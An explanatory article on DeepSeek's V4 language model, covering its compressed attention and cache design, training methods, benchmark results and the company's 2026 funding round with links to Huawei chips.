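# DeepSeek V4, Huawei's AI Chips and DeepSeek's First Outside Funding in 2026

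## DeepSeek before V4, and the terms needed to follow the story

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. It develops large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and publishes them for anyone to download. It took no money from outside investors for almost three years, then began seeking some in the spring of 2026. On 24 April, during the funding talks, DeepSeek released a preview of V4, its largest model, and the chip and telecoms company Huawei announced that its Ascend AI chips would run it. DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation above $50 billion in a round that closed in mid-June, according to Reuters' *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* (2026), which relied on reporting by The Information.

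The timing suggests that V4 and its Huawei link had a good deal to do with the funding. Lazarus (2026), in *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*, traces DeepSeek's reported valuation from $10 billion in mid-April to at least $45 billion by 6 May, and V4 was released between those dates. But investors had been asking to put money into DeepSeek for about a year before V4 existed, and the company's earlier dealings with them were more complicated than a plain refusal.

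### A laboratory with a hedge fund behind it

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades using mathematical models and managed more than 100 billion yuan in 2021. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had studied AI at university and kept buying far more computing power than trading required. The journalist Yu Lili described the purchases in *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023). The first cluster cost about 200 million yuan and held 1,100 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most AI runs. The second, two years later, cost 1 billion yuan and held about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. People in the industry then considered 10,000 A100s the minimum for training a large model from scratch. By one Chinese count, at most five companies in the country, including High-Flyer, had more than 10,000 GPUs.

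High-Flyer turned its AI laboratory into a separate company in 2023 and gave it a research budget. Liang's aim was artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of human ability, and he told Yu that he could probably not find a commercial reason for the work if he had to. He discussed funding with venture capitalists that year, but they wanted products soon and a way to sell their stakes. He concluded that a research-first company would struggle to raise money from them. Investors were at least as reluctant as he was in 2023.

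By July 2024 Liang sounded more self-sufficient. In an interview that ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates in full, he said he had no plans to raise money in the short term. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said; the problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips. He also had no immediate plans to commercialize, because DeepSeek would build the underlying models and leave applications to others. Of the seven Chinese start-ups then building large models, it was the only one that had not raised capital. It did have customers, and it had just set off a price war in China by offering its V2 model at about one-seventieth the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Liang said that price still left a small profit.

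The offers came after DeepSeek became famous in January 2025. GZERO Media, citing the Wall Street Journal, named the Chinese technology groups Tencent and Alibaba among those that tried to invest. Liang declined, reportedly because he was wary of any investment that might change the company's practice of giving its models away. Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026) write that DeepSeek relied entirely on Liang's personal wealth until the 2026 round. Other accounts say the money came from High-Flyer, but Liang controls that fund.

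Large companies wanted a stake in DeepSeek long before V4, so the model cannot be what first drew their interest. It may have raised the price they were willing to pay, or Liang may have changed his mind for other reasons around the time of the release.

### V3, R1 and the January 2025 selloff

DeepSeek's fame rested on two models. V3 came out in December 2024, and DeepSeek (2024), in its technical report on the model, put the cost of training at $5.576 million. That was based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The report says the figure covers only the official training run and leaves out earlier research and trial experiments. The figure also doesn't measure what the company had spent on hardware, since it prices the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them. High-Flyer's second cluster alone had cost about $150 million. Still, the figure was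 startlingly low for one training run, and Gordon (2026), in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*, recalls that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called it a "joke of a budget".

R1 followed on 20 January 2025. It was the same size as V3, but DeepSeek had trained it to reason at length before answering. It did this mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens the patterns that lead to good ones. The review *LLMs4All* (2025) rates R1's reasoning on a par with that of o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time.

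A week later, on Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by almost 17%, which wiped out $593 billion of its market value, the largest one-day loss of any company in Wall Street's history. The Nasdaq index lost 3.1% and the Philadelphia index of chip companies 9.2%, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. DeepSeek's app had meanwhile overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store. Investors reasoned that if a good model cost so little to train, the world might need fewer chips and data centres than they had assumed. But Liang had been complaining for half a year that he could not get enough advanced chips.

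US markets recovered. The more lasting effect was in China, where other laboratories also began to publish their models and, as Gordon notes, investors returned to a technology sector they had written down.

Several updates followed, and the last before V4 was V3.2, in December 2025. DeepSeek measures V4's savings against this model. In its report on V3.2, DeepSeek (2025) describes the model as comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5. It also says that the gap between the best closed models and the open ones seemed to be growing, partly because developers of open models used too little computing power in the later stages of training.

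### Why DeepSeek was short of chips

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence for exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. High-Flyer had bought its A100s before that. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for Chinese customers, with slower links between chips. Washington barred the H800 too in 2023. For years officials reviewed licence applications with a presumption of denial, meaning exporters could expect a refusal. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and less advanced chips. But Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, noted on the day of the rule that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, believed China was "rejecting"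 the H200. How many chips DeepSeek had is uncertain. ChinaTalk cites a guess by the analyst Dylan Patel of more than 50,000 from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H800, while the company spoke publicly only of its 10,000 A100s. Even the higher number would be modest for a company that must use the same chips to train new models and serve millions of users.

### What a model does with a long text

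The rest of the story depends on what it costs to run a model, and one example explains most of the terms. Suppose a lawyer gives a model a 75,000-word case file and asks for a 300-word summary.

The model first splits the text into **tokens**, the whole words or pieces of words that it reads and writes. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, so the file is about 100,000 tokens long and the summary about 400. The **context window** is the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once. V3.2 has a window of about 128,000 tokens, which fits this file and little more. V4 has a window of a million tokens, which could fit nine such files and still leave room for its answer.

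Each token then passes through the model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. V3 has 671 billion of them, and using them all for every token would be slow and expensive. DeepSeek therefore builds its models as a **mixture of experts**. Most layers of V3 contain 256 small sub-networks, the "experts", plus one more that every token uses. For each token, the layer scores the 256 experts, picks the eight with the highest scores and combines their outputs, weighted by score. Each token uses only 37 billion parameters, or 5.5% of the total. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training V3 takes about 250 billion calculations per token, against 2,448 billion for a Llama model from Meta that uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, uses a smaller share of its parameters than V3, with 49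 billion active out of 1.6 trillion, according to DeepSeek (2026). This design reduces calculation but not memory use, since all the experts must stay in memory in case the next token needs them.

**Training** sets a model's parameters, and **inference** is every later use of the finished model. Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours. Producing the lawyer's summary is inference. DeepSeek pays for a training run once, but it pays for inference with each request.

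To write the summary the model has to keep referring back to the file. It does so through attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the ones before it. For every token the model computes a key, by which later tokens can find it, and a value, which is the information it hands on. Recomputing these for the whole file at each new word would be wasteful, so the model stores them in the **KV cache** (for "key" and "value"). The price is memory. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives the formula for a standard design:

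bytes per token = 2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The 2 stands for one key and one value, and the heads are parallel units of attention that each keep their own keys and values. Llama-3-70B, another Meta model, has 80 layers, 8 such heads and 128 numbers per head at 2 bytes each, so each token takes 327,680 bytes. For a single user's text, the cache takes up 42 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens and 328 gigabytes at a million, which is more than the combined memory of four Nvidia H100 chips.

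DeepSeek had been working on this for years. V3 compresses the keys and values of all heads into one short list of numbers and stores only that. Zhao and colleagues put its cache at about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for the 405-billion-parameter Llama. Compression reduces the memory each token needs, but the cache still grows in proportion to the length of the text. At V3's rate, a million tokens would need about 70 gigabytes, nearly the whole memory of an H100.

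Inference has two phases, which place different demands on a chip. During **prefill** the model reads the lawyer's file. All 100,000 tokens are available from the start, so the chip can process many of them at once, and its calculating speed is the limit. During **decode** the model writes the 400 tokens of the summary one at a time, since each depends on the last. Each step takes little calculation but requires reading the stored cache, so memory speed is the limit. DeepSeek ran the two phases of V3 on separate groups of machines, with at least 32 chips in a prefill group and 320 in a decode group. Huawei has gone further and designed different versions of its newest Ascend chip for the two phases.

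V3.2 made long texts easier to process in another way. A quick scoring step ranks all earlier tokens, and the model then applies full attention only to the 2,048 that score highest, or about one in fifty for a 100,000-token file. The model must still score every earlier token and keep them all in the cache.

### Open weights and valuations

DeepSeek publishes its models as **open weights**, which means anyone may download the parameters (also called weights), run them and modify them. The training data stays private. A bank that runs V3.2 on its own servers pays DeepSeek nothing. A bank that doesn't want to own servers can send its requests to DeepSeek over the internet, through an API, and pay by the token. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis of leaked minutes from a 2026 meeting between Liang and investors, infers that the company's business revenue must come from customers who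 pay for the API. Rival firms can download the model and sell the same service, so DeepSeek has to compete with them on price and quality. Its income therefore depends more on efficient inference, and on having enough chips to provide it, than on exclusive ownership of the model.

The **pre-money valuation** is the value investors agree on for such a company before their cash arrives, and the **post-money valuation** is that value plus the cash. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts the June round at roughly 50 billion yuan and the post-money valuation at about 350.88 billion yuan ($51.82 billion). That implies a pre-money valuation of about 301 billion yuan, and the new money corresponds to about 14% of the company. If 350.88 billion had been the pre-money figure, the same 50 billion would have bought only 12.5%. News reports of funding talks often don't specify which valuation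 they mean, so part of a reported jump in value can come from the difference in definition, but that difference can't account for a rise from $10 billion to $45 billion.

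## How V4 cuts the memory and computing cost of long inputs

The KV cache and the computation for attention both grow with the length of a text, and DeepSeek redesigned V4's attention to slow that growth. DeepSeek estimates that at a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 10% of V3.2's cache and 27% of its computation per token, while V4-Flash needs 7% of the cache and 10% of the computation. Calculations based on the published design give results close to all four estimates.

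### Why ordinary attention gets expensive

For each new token, an attention layer computes a list of numbers called a query. It compares the query with the stored key of every earlier token by multiplying the two, which gives each token a match score. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the stored values. The millionth token takes about a million comparisons, and reading a whole text of n tokens takes about n²/2 for every head in every layer. The lawyer's 100,000-token file takes about 5 billion comparisons. A million-token text is ten times as long but takes about 500 billion, a hundred times as many.

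The cache grows more slowly but starts from a high base. If V4-Pro, with its 61 layers, used the same standard attention as Llama-3-70B, one text of 1,048,576 tokens, the exact length (2²⁰) that engineers mean by "1M", would need a cache of 244 GiB. (A GiB is 2³⁰ bytes, about 7% more than a gigabyte.)

V3.2's quick scoring step avoids most of the full comparisons, but at a million tokens the scoring itself accounts for most of the model's computation. V4 also scores and selects, but from a much shorter list.

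### Compressed Sparse Attention: one entry for four tokens

Thirty of V4-Pro's 61 layers use what DeepSeek calls Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA), which stores one cache entry for every four tokens.

To make an entry, the layer computes two versions of each token's content, Cᵃ and Cᵇ, each a list of 512 numbers. Version a goes into the entry for the token's own block of four, and version b into the entry for the next block. The entry for block i is therefore a weighted sum over eight tokens:

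entry(i) = Σ Sᵃ(j) × Cᵃ(j) + Σ Sᵇ(j) × Cᵇ(j)

In the sum marked a, j runs over the block's own tokens, from 4i to 4i + 3. In the sum marked b, it runs over the four before them, from 4i − 4 to 4i − 1. The weights S come from a softmax, a standard function that turns any list of scores into positive weights adding up to 1:

S(j) = exp(Z(j) + B(j)) ÷ (the sum of exp(Z + B) over all eight tokens)

The layer computes Z(j) from the token itself, while B(j) is a learned adjustment for the token's place in the block. Each of the 512 numbers has its own set of eight weights. If all eight scores are equal, the result is a plain average. If one score is 3 higher than the rest, that token gets about 74% of the weight and each of the others gets less than 4%. In a contract, a name or a sum of money could dominate its entry this way, with the filler words around it contributing very little.

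Every token contributes to two entries, but the layer makes a new entry only every four tokens, so the list is still a quarter as long as the text. The engineer yiliu30 explains in *ds v4* that the entries overlap because neighbouring tokens on either side of a block boundary would otherwise share no entry.

Each entry serves as both key and value, so V4 stores one list instead of two. V4 records position by rotating the last 64 of the 512 numbers by an angle that depends on the token's position in the text. When the model compares a query with a key, the two rotations combine so that only the distance between the tokens matters. Values normally aren't rotated, but here the value is also the key, so the output would otherwise depend on absolute positions. According to the team behind vLLM, an open-source program for running models, V4 fixes this by rotating the output back by the position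 of the current token, so that again only distances matter.

A million-token text still leaves 262,144 entries in each of these layers, too many to read in full for every new token. V4 therefore keeps V3.2's scoring step, the indexer, and runs it on the compressed list. Next to each entry the layer stores a shorter indexer key K of 128 numbers, which it makes by the same kind of compression. For the current token t it computes 64 indexer queries q, one for each indexer head h, and 64 weights w. The score of entry s is

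score(t, s) = Σ w(t, h) × ReLU(q(t, h) · K(s)), summed over h = 1 to 64

The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the results. ReLU replaces any negative result with zero, so a head with a poor match adds nothing. If there were only two heads, with dot products of 3 and −2 and weights of 0.5 and 0.8, the score would be 0.5 × 3 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.5.

V4-Pro then reads only the 1,024 entries with the highest scores, or one in 256 when the window is full. V4-Flash reads 512. Since each entry stands for four tokens, Pro's 1,024 entries cover about 4,096 tokens, which is twice as many tokens as V3.2 reads, from half as many entries. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026), by the developers of SGLang, another program for running models, reports that a naive selection of the top entries from some 260,000 candidates can take more than 100 microseconds, longer than the scoring before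 it or the attention after it. The developers wrote a special routine that takes about 15 microseconds.

Attention in V4-Pro uses 128 heads, each of which produces 512 numbers. Each layer has to condense those 65,536 numbers into 7,168 for the next stage. Doing this with one large matrix would take 470 million parameters per layer, or 29 billion across 61 layers, which is more than half of the 49 billion that V4-Pro uses per token. DeepSeek instead splits the numbers into 16 groups, condenses each group with a smaller matrix, and combines the results with one more matrix. Together these matrices have about 184 million parameters per layer.

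### Heavily Compressed Attention: one entry for 128 tokens

The other 31 layers use Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA). The merging works as in CSA, with learned softmax weights, but over 128 tokens and without overlap:

entry(i) = Σ S(j) × C(j), for j from 128i to 128i + 127

HCA layers compress a million tokens into 8,192 entries. That is few enough for every head to attend to all of them, so these layers need no indexer or indexer keys. V4-Pro starts with two HCA layers and then alternates between CSA and HCA. The first two of V4-Flash's 43 layers use only a short window of recent tokens, and the rest alternate in the same way.

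In principle, the two types complement each other. A CSA layer can pick out a particular clause on page 900 but skips nearly everything else, while an HCA layer covers the whole document at very low resolution. It is less clear how much V4 needed both. DeepSeek acknowledges that it kept many already tested components to limit risk, which made the architecture relatively complex. By September 2026 it had dropped the HCA layers from the follow-up model, V4.1-Flash. Merging also discards detail, and in DeepSeek's own retrieval test V4's accuracy declines beyond 128,000 tokens.

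### Why V4 keeps the last 128 tokens uncompressed

A language model may use only earlier tokens when it predicts the next one, a rule called causality. During training, the model predicts every token of a text in parallel, so the later tokens are also in memory. If the prediction at position 50 could use an HCA entry made from positions 0 to 127, that entry would include information from token 51, the one the model is trying to predict. During decode, the layer can't make the entry yet because tokens 51 to 127 don't exist.

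V4 therefore reads only entries from completed blocks. On their own, these would leave out the most recent tokens, which usually matter most for predicting the next one. At position 300, for example, an HCA layer has two complete blocks, which cover positions 0 to 255, while the tokens from 256 onwards belong to an unfinished block. To include them, every layer also keeps the last 128 tokens uncompressed in a sliding window. At position 300, the window reaches back to position 173, so it overlaps the completed blocks.

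In CSA layers, an unfinished block hides at most a few tokens, so the window there mainly provides local detail. The windows of all 61 layers together take only about 8 megabytes in 16-bit storage, whatever the length of the text.

### Working out the cache

The size of V4-Pro's cache follows from these numbers. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per number, a text of 1,048,576 tokens requires:

| Part of the cache | Layers | Entries per layer | Numbers per entry | Size |
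|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro, CSA entries | 30 | 262,144 | 512 | 7.50 GiB |
| V4-Pro, CSA indexer keys | 30 | 262,144 | 128 | 1.88 GiB |
| V4-Pro, HCA entries | 31 | 8,192 | 512 | 0.24 GiB |
| **V4-Pro, total** | 61 | | | **9.62 GiB** |
| **V3.2, total** | 61 | 1,048,576 | 576 + 128 | **83.9 GiB** |

V3.2's 576 numbers are one token's compressed keys and values, and its 128 are the indexer key. vLLM's totals are the same, 9.62 GiB for V4-Pro and 83.9 GiB for V3.2, which makes V4-Pro's cache about 8.7 times smaller. Most of the reduction comes from storing about an eighth as many entries, because half of V4-Pro's layers store almost nothing and the other half store a quarter as many entries as V3.2's layers do.

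In this comparison, V4-Pro needs 11.5% of V3.2's cache, a little more than the 10% that DeepSeek reports. The rest of the difference comes from how the models store numbers. In practice, V4 stores most of each entry in 8-bit numbers and uses 16 bits only for the 64 numbers that encode position. With scale factors and padding, an entry takes 584 bytes, compared with 1,024 in full 16-bit storage. yiliu30 puts V4-Pro's total cache at about 5.39 GiB.

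V3.2 can use 8-bit storage too, so comparing that figure with its 83.9 GiB would be misleading. According to vLLM, V3.2's main cache takes 656 bytes per token per layer in that format. An 8-bit indexer key adds 132 bytes, which brings the full cache to about 46.9 GiB. V4-Pro's cache is then 11.5% of V3.2's again, because 8-bit storage shrinks both by about the same proportion. V4 also uses 4-bit indexer keys, which take about 68 bytes each with their scale factors and reduce V4-Pro's cache to 4.9 GiB, or 10.5% of V3.2's. DeepSeek's 10% therefore looks like a fair comparison of the two models as the company would run them, and nearly all of the saving comes from merging tokens.

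The same method puts V4-Flash's cache at about 3.4 GiB, or roughly 3,500 bytes per token, based on its 21 CSA layers and 20 HCA layers. *Physically Partitioned KVCache Format for CPU--GPU Load Balancing in MoE Inference* (2026) gives the same layer counts. The estimate is 7.3% of V3.2's cache, close to the 7% that DeepSeek reports. It is also consistent with *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), which reports that the newer model's cache takes 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of V4-Flash's.

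DeepSeek also says V4's cache is about 2% of the size a common standard design would need. This figure does compare V4's low-precision storage with a 16-bit cache. For V4-Pro, the cache is 4.9 GiB, compared with the 244 GiB calculated above. The figure is correct, but it makes V4's improvement look larger than a comparison with V3.2 would, because V3.2 had already achieved most of the reduction.

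V4-Pro needs about 0.5 gigabytes of cache for the lawyer's file, while V3.2 needs about 4.8. The ratio is nearly the same at any length because both caches grow in proportion to the text.

### Working out the computation

The saving in computation, by contrast, depends heavily on length. DeepSeek's 27% and 10% figures apply to a single token at the end of a million-token text. DeepSeek labels the underlying curves, for both computation and cache, as estimates. The computation estimates count operations rather than running time.

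A rough count shows where the percentages come from. It takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter and for each pair of numbers that the indexer or the attention multiplies. Low-precision operations are cheaper, so the count treats an 8-bit operation as one unit, a 16-bit operation as two and a 4-bit operation as half, in line with the weights DeepSeek uses in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. It also assumes that V3.2 has as many indexer heads and attention heads as V4-Pro. The results are in billions of units per token, at 1,048,576 tokens:

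| | V3.2 | V4-Pro | V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 74 | 98 | 26 |
| Indexer scoring | 1,048 | 64 | 45 |
| Attention | 70 | 153 | 47 |
| **Total** | **1,192** | **315** | **118** |
| Share of V3.2 | 100% | 26% | 10% |
| DeepSeek's estimate | | 27% | 10% |

V3.2's scoring step makes up 88% of its total. V4-Pro cuts this step by a factor of 16 because it has a quarter as many entries to score, scores them in only half the layers, and uses 4-bit numbers, which count half as much as 8-bit ones. Some of this saving is lost because V4-Pro's HCA layers read all 8,192 entries and the model has more active parameters than V3.2.

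V4-Pro saves less computation on shorter texts because they require less scoring. By the same count, it uses about 56% of V3.2's computation per token on the lawyer's 100,000-token file. On a short question the two models use roughly the same amount, so a customer who never sends long documents would hardly benefit from V4-Pro's new attention. V4-Flash needs less computation at any length because it uses only 13 billion parameters per token.

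The computation V4 needs to read a text still grows quadratically with the text's length. For a text of n tokens, the indexer in each CSA layer compares each token with all the earlier entries, which takes about n²/8 comparisons, compared with n²/2 in ordinary attention. An HCA layer makes about n²/256. Doubling the length of the text still requires up to four times as many comparisons, though far fewer than ordinary attention would need.

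Measured speeds support at least part of this. LMSYS compared texts of 4,000 and 900,000 tokens and found that V4's writing speed fell by less than 10%, from 199 tokens a second to 180 on Nvidia's B200 chips and from 266 to 240 on the older H200. These appear to be speeds for one request at a time. The chips then spend much of their time reading the model's parameters, which takes equally long for any text, so speed holds steady more easily than on a busy server. The test doesn't measure how many long conversations a server can handle at once, which matters more for the price.

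### Smaller parameters and a cache on disk

The number of conversations depends on how much memory remains after the parameters are loaded. V4-Pro has more than twice as many parameters as V3.2, and nearly all of them belong to experts that must stay in memory. DeepSeek therefore stores the experts' parameters in 4 bits each. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so each group of 32 parameters shares a scale factor that adjusts those values to the group's range.

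Rounding a model this coarsely after training can damage it, so DeepSeek introduced the rounding during the later stages of training to let V4 adapt. The training software keeps a 32-bit copy of each parameter, rounds it to 4 bits, converts the result to 8 bits for the calculation, and applies any correction to the 32-bit copy. The conversion from 4 to 8 bits loses no information, so DeepSeek could reuse its existing 8-bit training software.

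On current chips, data in the 4-bit format uses less memory and takes less time to read, but the format doesn't raise the peak speed of the arithmetic. DeepSeek says future hardware could in theory make these operations a third more efficient.

Even so, V4-Pro's parameters take up roughly 850 gigabytes, compared with about 670 for V3.2 at 8 bits each. The smaller cache saves about 45 gigabytes per million-token conversation, so V4-Pro needs less memory overall only once a system handles about four such conversations at a time, or about forty with files the size of the lawyer's. A service as busy as DeepSeek's easily has enough simultaneous conversations to save memory overall, but a small firm that runs the model for its own staff might not.

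DeepSeek also saves work between requests. If the lawyer asks a second question about the same file, the model would normally have to read all 100,000 tokens again. The same happens with agents, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps, because each step adds to a record that the model has to reread. DeepSeek avoids this by keeping the compressed entries on disk and loading them when a new request begins with the same text. The model then processes only the new part and any tokens in the last unfinished block.

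The sliding windows make this harder. Their entries are uncompressed and exist in every layer, so storing them for every token would take about eight times as much space as the compressed entries. DeepSeek's technical report on V4 describes three options: store them all, store the window at regular intervals, or store none and recompute them. To recompute them, the model has to go back 128 tokens for every layer, because each layer's window depends on the previous 128 tokens in the layer below. For V4-Pro's 61 layers, that is 7,808 tokens.

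*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that full recomputation took too much computation in everyday operation. DeepSeek instead saved the windows at the end of the user's prompt and the end of the model's answer, and kept enough disk space for saved data to last more than 72 hours under typical use. The windows took up nearly half of the stored cache. In V4-Pro, one saved set of windows takes about 4.6 megabytes, as much as the compressed entries for some 900 tokens, so in a chat with short turns the windows can take up more space than the compressed entries for the text. The reported reductions to 10% and 7% apply to the cache in a chip's memory while the model is working, so they overstate the saving on disk.

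### Training a model of this size

DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens and V4-Flash on 32 trillion, and made a particular effort to collect long documents such as scientific papers and technical reports. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, Pro's training took about 10²⁵ operations. Training began with texts of 4,000 tokens, then increased to 16,000, 64,000, and finally a million. The models also started with ordinary attention, which reads every entry. Flash used it for the first trillion tokens and Pro for longer. DeepSeek began selecting entries at the 64,000-token stage, after briefly training the indexer alone.

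Two changes to the training recipe have little to do with long texts but helped DeepSeek train such a large model. One concerns residual connections, the paths that carry information past each layer. Normally a layer adds its output to its input and passes on the sum. V4 widens this path to four parallel streams X, which it mixes at every layer l:

X(l+1) = B X(l) + C F(A X(l))

F is the layer itself, A combines the four streams into its input, C distributes its output, and B mixes the streams with one another. An earlier version, called hyper-connections, often became unstable when DeepSeek stacked many layers. The risk comes from multiplying by B at every layer. If each layer amplified the signal by 10%, the signal would grow more than 300-fold over 61 layers.

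DeepSeek's manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) prevent this by requiring that B contain no negative numbers and that each row and column add up to 1. Such a matrix can mix the streams but cannot amplify them. The same holds for any product of such matrices, so stacking many layers doesn't amplify the streams either. The model enforces this by making all the numbers positive and then rescaling the columns and rows in turn, 20 times over. DeepSeek puts the extra time at 6.7% of a training stage.

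The other change is the optimizer, the rule that turns the model's errors into adjustments of its parameters. The usual choice, AdamW, scales the adjustment of each parameter separately. For most of V4, DeepSeek used Muon, which treats a whole matrix of parameters at once. A raw adjustment M often pushes strongly in a few directions and weakly in the rest. Muon makes the pushes roughly equal by repeating the step

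M → aM + b(MMᵀ)M + c(MMᵀ)²M

This replaces the strength σ of each direction with aσ + bσ³ + cσ⁵. DeepSeek repeats the step ten times. The first eight use a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315, which raise small strengths quickly but don't settle at 1, since a strength of exactly 1 would drop to 0.70. The last two use 2, −1.5 and 0.5, which add up to 1, so a strength of 1 stays at 1. DeepSeek says Muon makes learning faster and training more stable.

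The loss, which measures the model's prediction errors, still jumped repeatedly during training. DeepSeek could go back to a state saved before a jump, but the jumps came back. Its engineers traced them to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers. The routing, which chooses the experts for each token, seemed to make those values more extreme.

DeepSeek found two remedies. Anticipatory Routing chooses the experts with a slightly older copy of the model's parameters and uses the current parameters for everything else, so a sudden change in the parameters can't immediately alter the routing and feed back on itself. Because this adds about 20% to the running time, the software rewinds training a short way and turns the method on only after a jump, then returns to normal training later. The second, cruder remedy, SwiGLU clamping, cuts off extreme values inside the experts by limiting one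 component to between −10 and 10 and capping another at 10. DeepSeek kept it on throughout the training of both models.

DeepSeek reports that neither remedy harmed the model's performance, but says it doesn't sufficiently understand why they work. It kept the cap of 10 for V4.1-Flash, which it trained on 45 trillion tokens "with no instability".

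## How well V4 performed

Three evaluations placed V4 among the best open models but behind the best American ones, though they disagreed on how far behind. DeepSeek's own test results and an independent score both came out on 24 April, and a US government evaluation followed on 1 May. Investors could consult all three before DeepSeek's reported valuation reached $45 billion or more on 6 May.

### DeepSeek's own results

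DeepSeek compared V4-Pro, at its highest reasoning setting, with three American models and two open Chinese ones. The selection below includes one of the Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. A dash means DeepSeek gave no score.

| Test | V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE Verified (%) | 80.6 | 80.8 | – | 80.6 | 80.2 |
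| Codeforces (rating) | 3206 | – | 3168 | 3052 | – |
| SimpleQA-Verified (%) | 57.9 | 46.2 | 45.3 | 75.6 | 36.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools (%) | 37.7 | 40.0 | 39.8 | 44.4 | 36.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (%) | 48.2 | 53.1 | 52.0 | 51.6 | 54.0 |
| MRCR, a million tokens | 83.5 | 92.9 | – | 76.3 | – |

In SWE Verified, a model has to fix real problems from open-source software projects by changing the code so that the project's tests pass. The four scores are within a point of one another, so this benchmark no longer separates the leading models.

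Codeforces is a website that runs programming contests and rates contestants on a scale like the one used in chess. DeepSeek estimated V4's rating by having the model write 32 solutions to each of 114 problems from 2025 contests, then simulating a contestant who submitted ten of the solutions to each problem in random order. For each solved problem, V4 received the median score of the people who had solved it after the same number of failed attempts, so its own speed didn't count. DeepSeek says this rating would place V4 23rd among human contestants.

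SimpleQA-Verified measures how well a model answers short factual questions from memory. V4-Pro leads the other open models by about 20 points but is well behind Gemini. Its size probably helps, since the smaller V4-Flash scores only 34.1.

Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of expert-level questions from many disciplines. Without tools, V4-Pro scores slightly higher than the other open models and lower than the American ones. When the models can search the web and run programs, V4-Pro scores lowest of the six. This matters for agents, which do most of their work through tools.

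In MRCR, an OpenAI test, the model has to reproduce the answer to one of several nearly identical requests in a very long conversation, such as requests for poems on the same subject. V4-Pro's results hold steady up to 128,000 tokens and then decline. The lawyer's 100,000-token file is within the steady range, but a file three times as long is not. V4's compression of the text may contribute to the decline, though other models also tend to get worse at retrieval as texts grow. With reasoning switched off, V4-Pro's score at a million tokens drops from 83.5 to 44.7, so a user who wants reliable answers from a very long text has to pay for reasoning as well as input.

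DeepSeek's own conclusion is more modest than some of these scores. The company rates V4's reasoning slightly below that of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and estimates that V4 trails the frontier by about 3 to 6 months.

DeepSeek also tested V4 on 30 coding tasks, chosen from about 200 that its engineers contributed from their own work. V4-Pro passed 67%, compared with 47% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 70% for Claude Opus 4.5, so it trailed Opus 4.5 by one task. DeepSeek then asked 85 of its developers and researchers whether V4-Pro was ready to be their main coding model. About half said yes and another 39% leaned towards yes. They had reasons to favour their employer's model, but they also complained about trivial mistakes, misread instructions and occasional overthinking.

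### What independent testers found

The company Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on models from many developers and combines the results in its Intelligence Index. *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026), which the company published on launch day, gave V4-Pro a score of 52, ten points more than V3.2 and two fewer than Kimi K2.6. A week later, its *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) listed Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro at 54, level with Kimi, which left V4 third among open models. All three models came from Chinese companies, so V4's quality alone didn't set DeepSeek apart from its Chinese rivals.

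OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led the index with 60. DeepSeek's comparison doesn't include that model. Mint's *DeepSeek is back* notes that GPT-5.5 came out only hours before V4.

The gap was larger on the hardest tests. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, the three open models scored between 4% and 12%, while GPT-5.5 scored 27%. On Terminal-Bench Hard, which involves writing code and operating a computer through text commands, the open models scored 43% to 46%, while GPT-5.5 scored 61%.

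Artificial Analysis also found that when V4-Pro didn't know the answer to a factual question, it gave a wrong one 94% of the time instead of declining to answer. If it does the same on SimpleQA-Verified, most of the 42% of questions it misses there are wrong answers rather than declined ones.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was the least impressed. It estimated that V4-Pro lagged the frontier by about 8 months and performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. It nevertheless called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. Some of its results, in percent:

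| Test | V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| FrontierScience (olympiad and research problems) | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (competition maths) | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| SWE Verified | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (translating programs into another language) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
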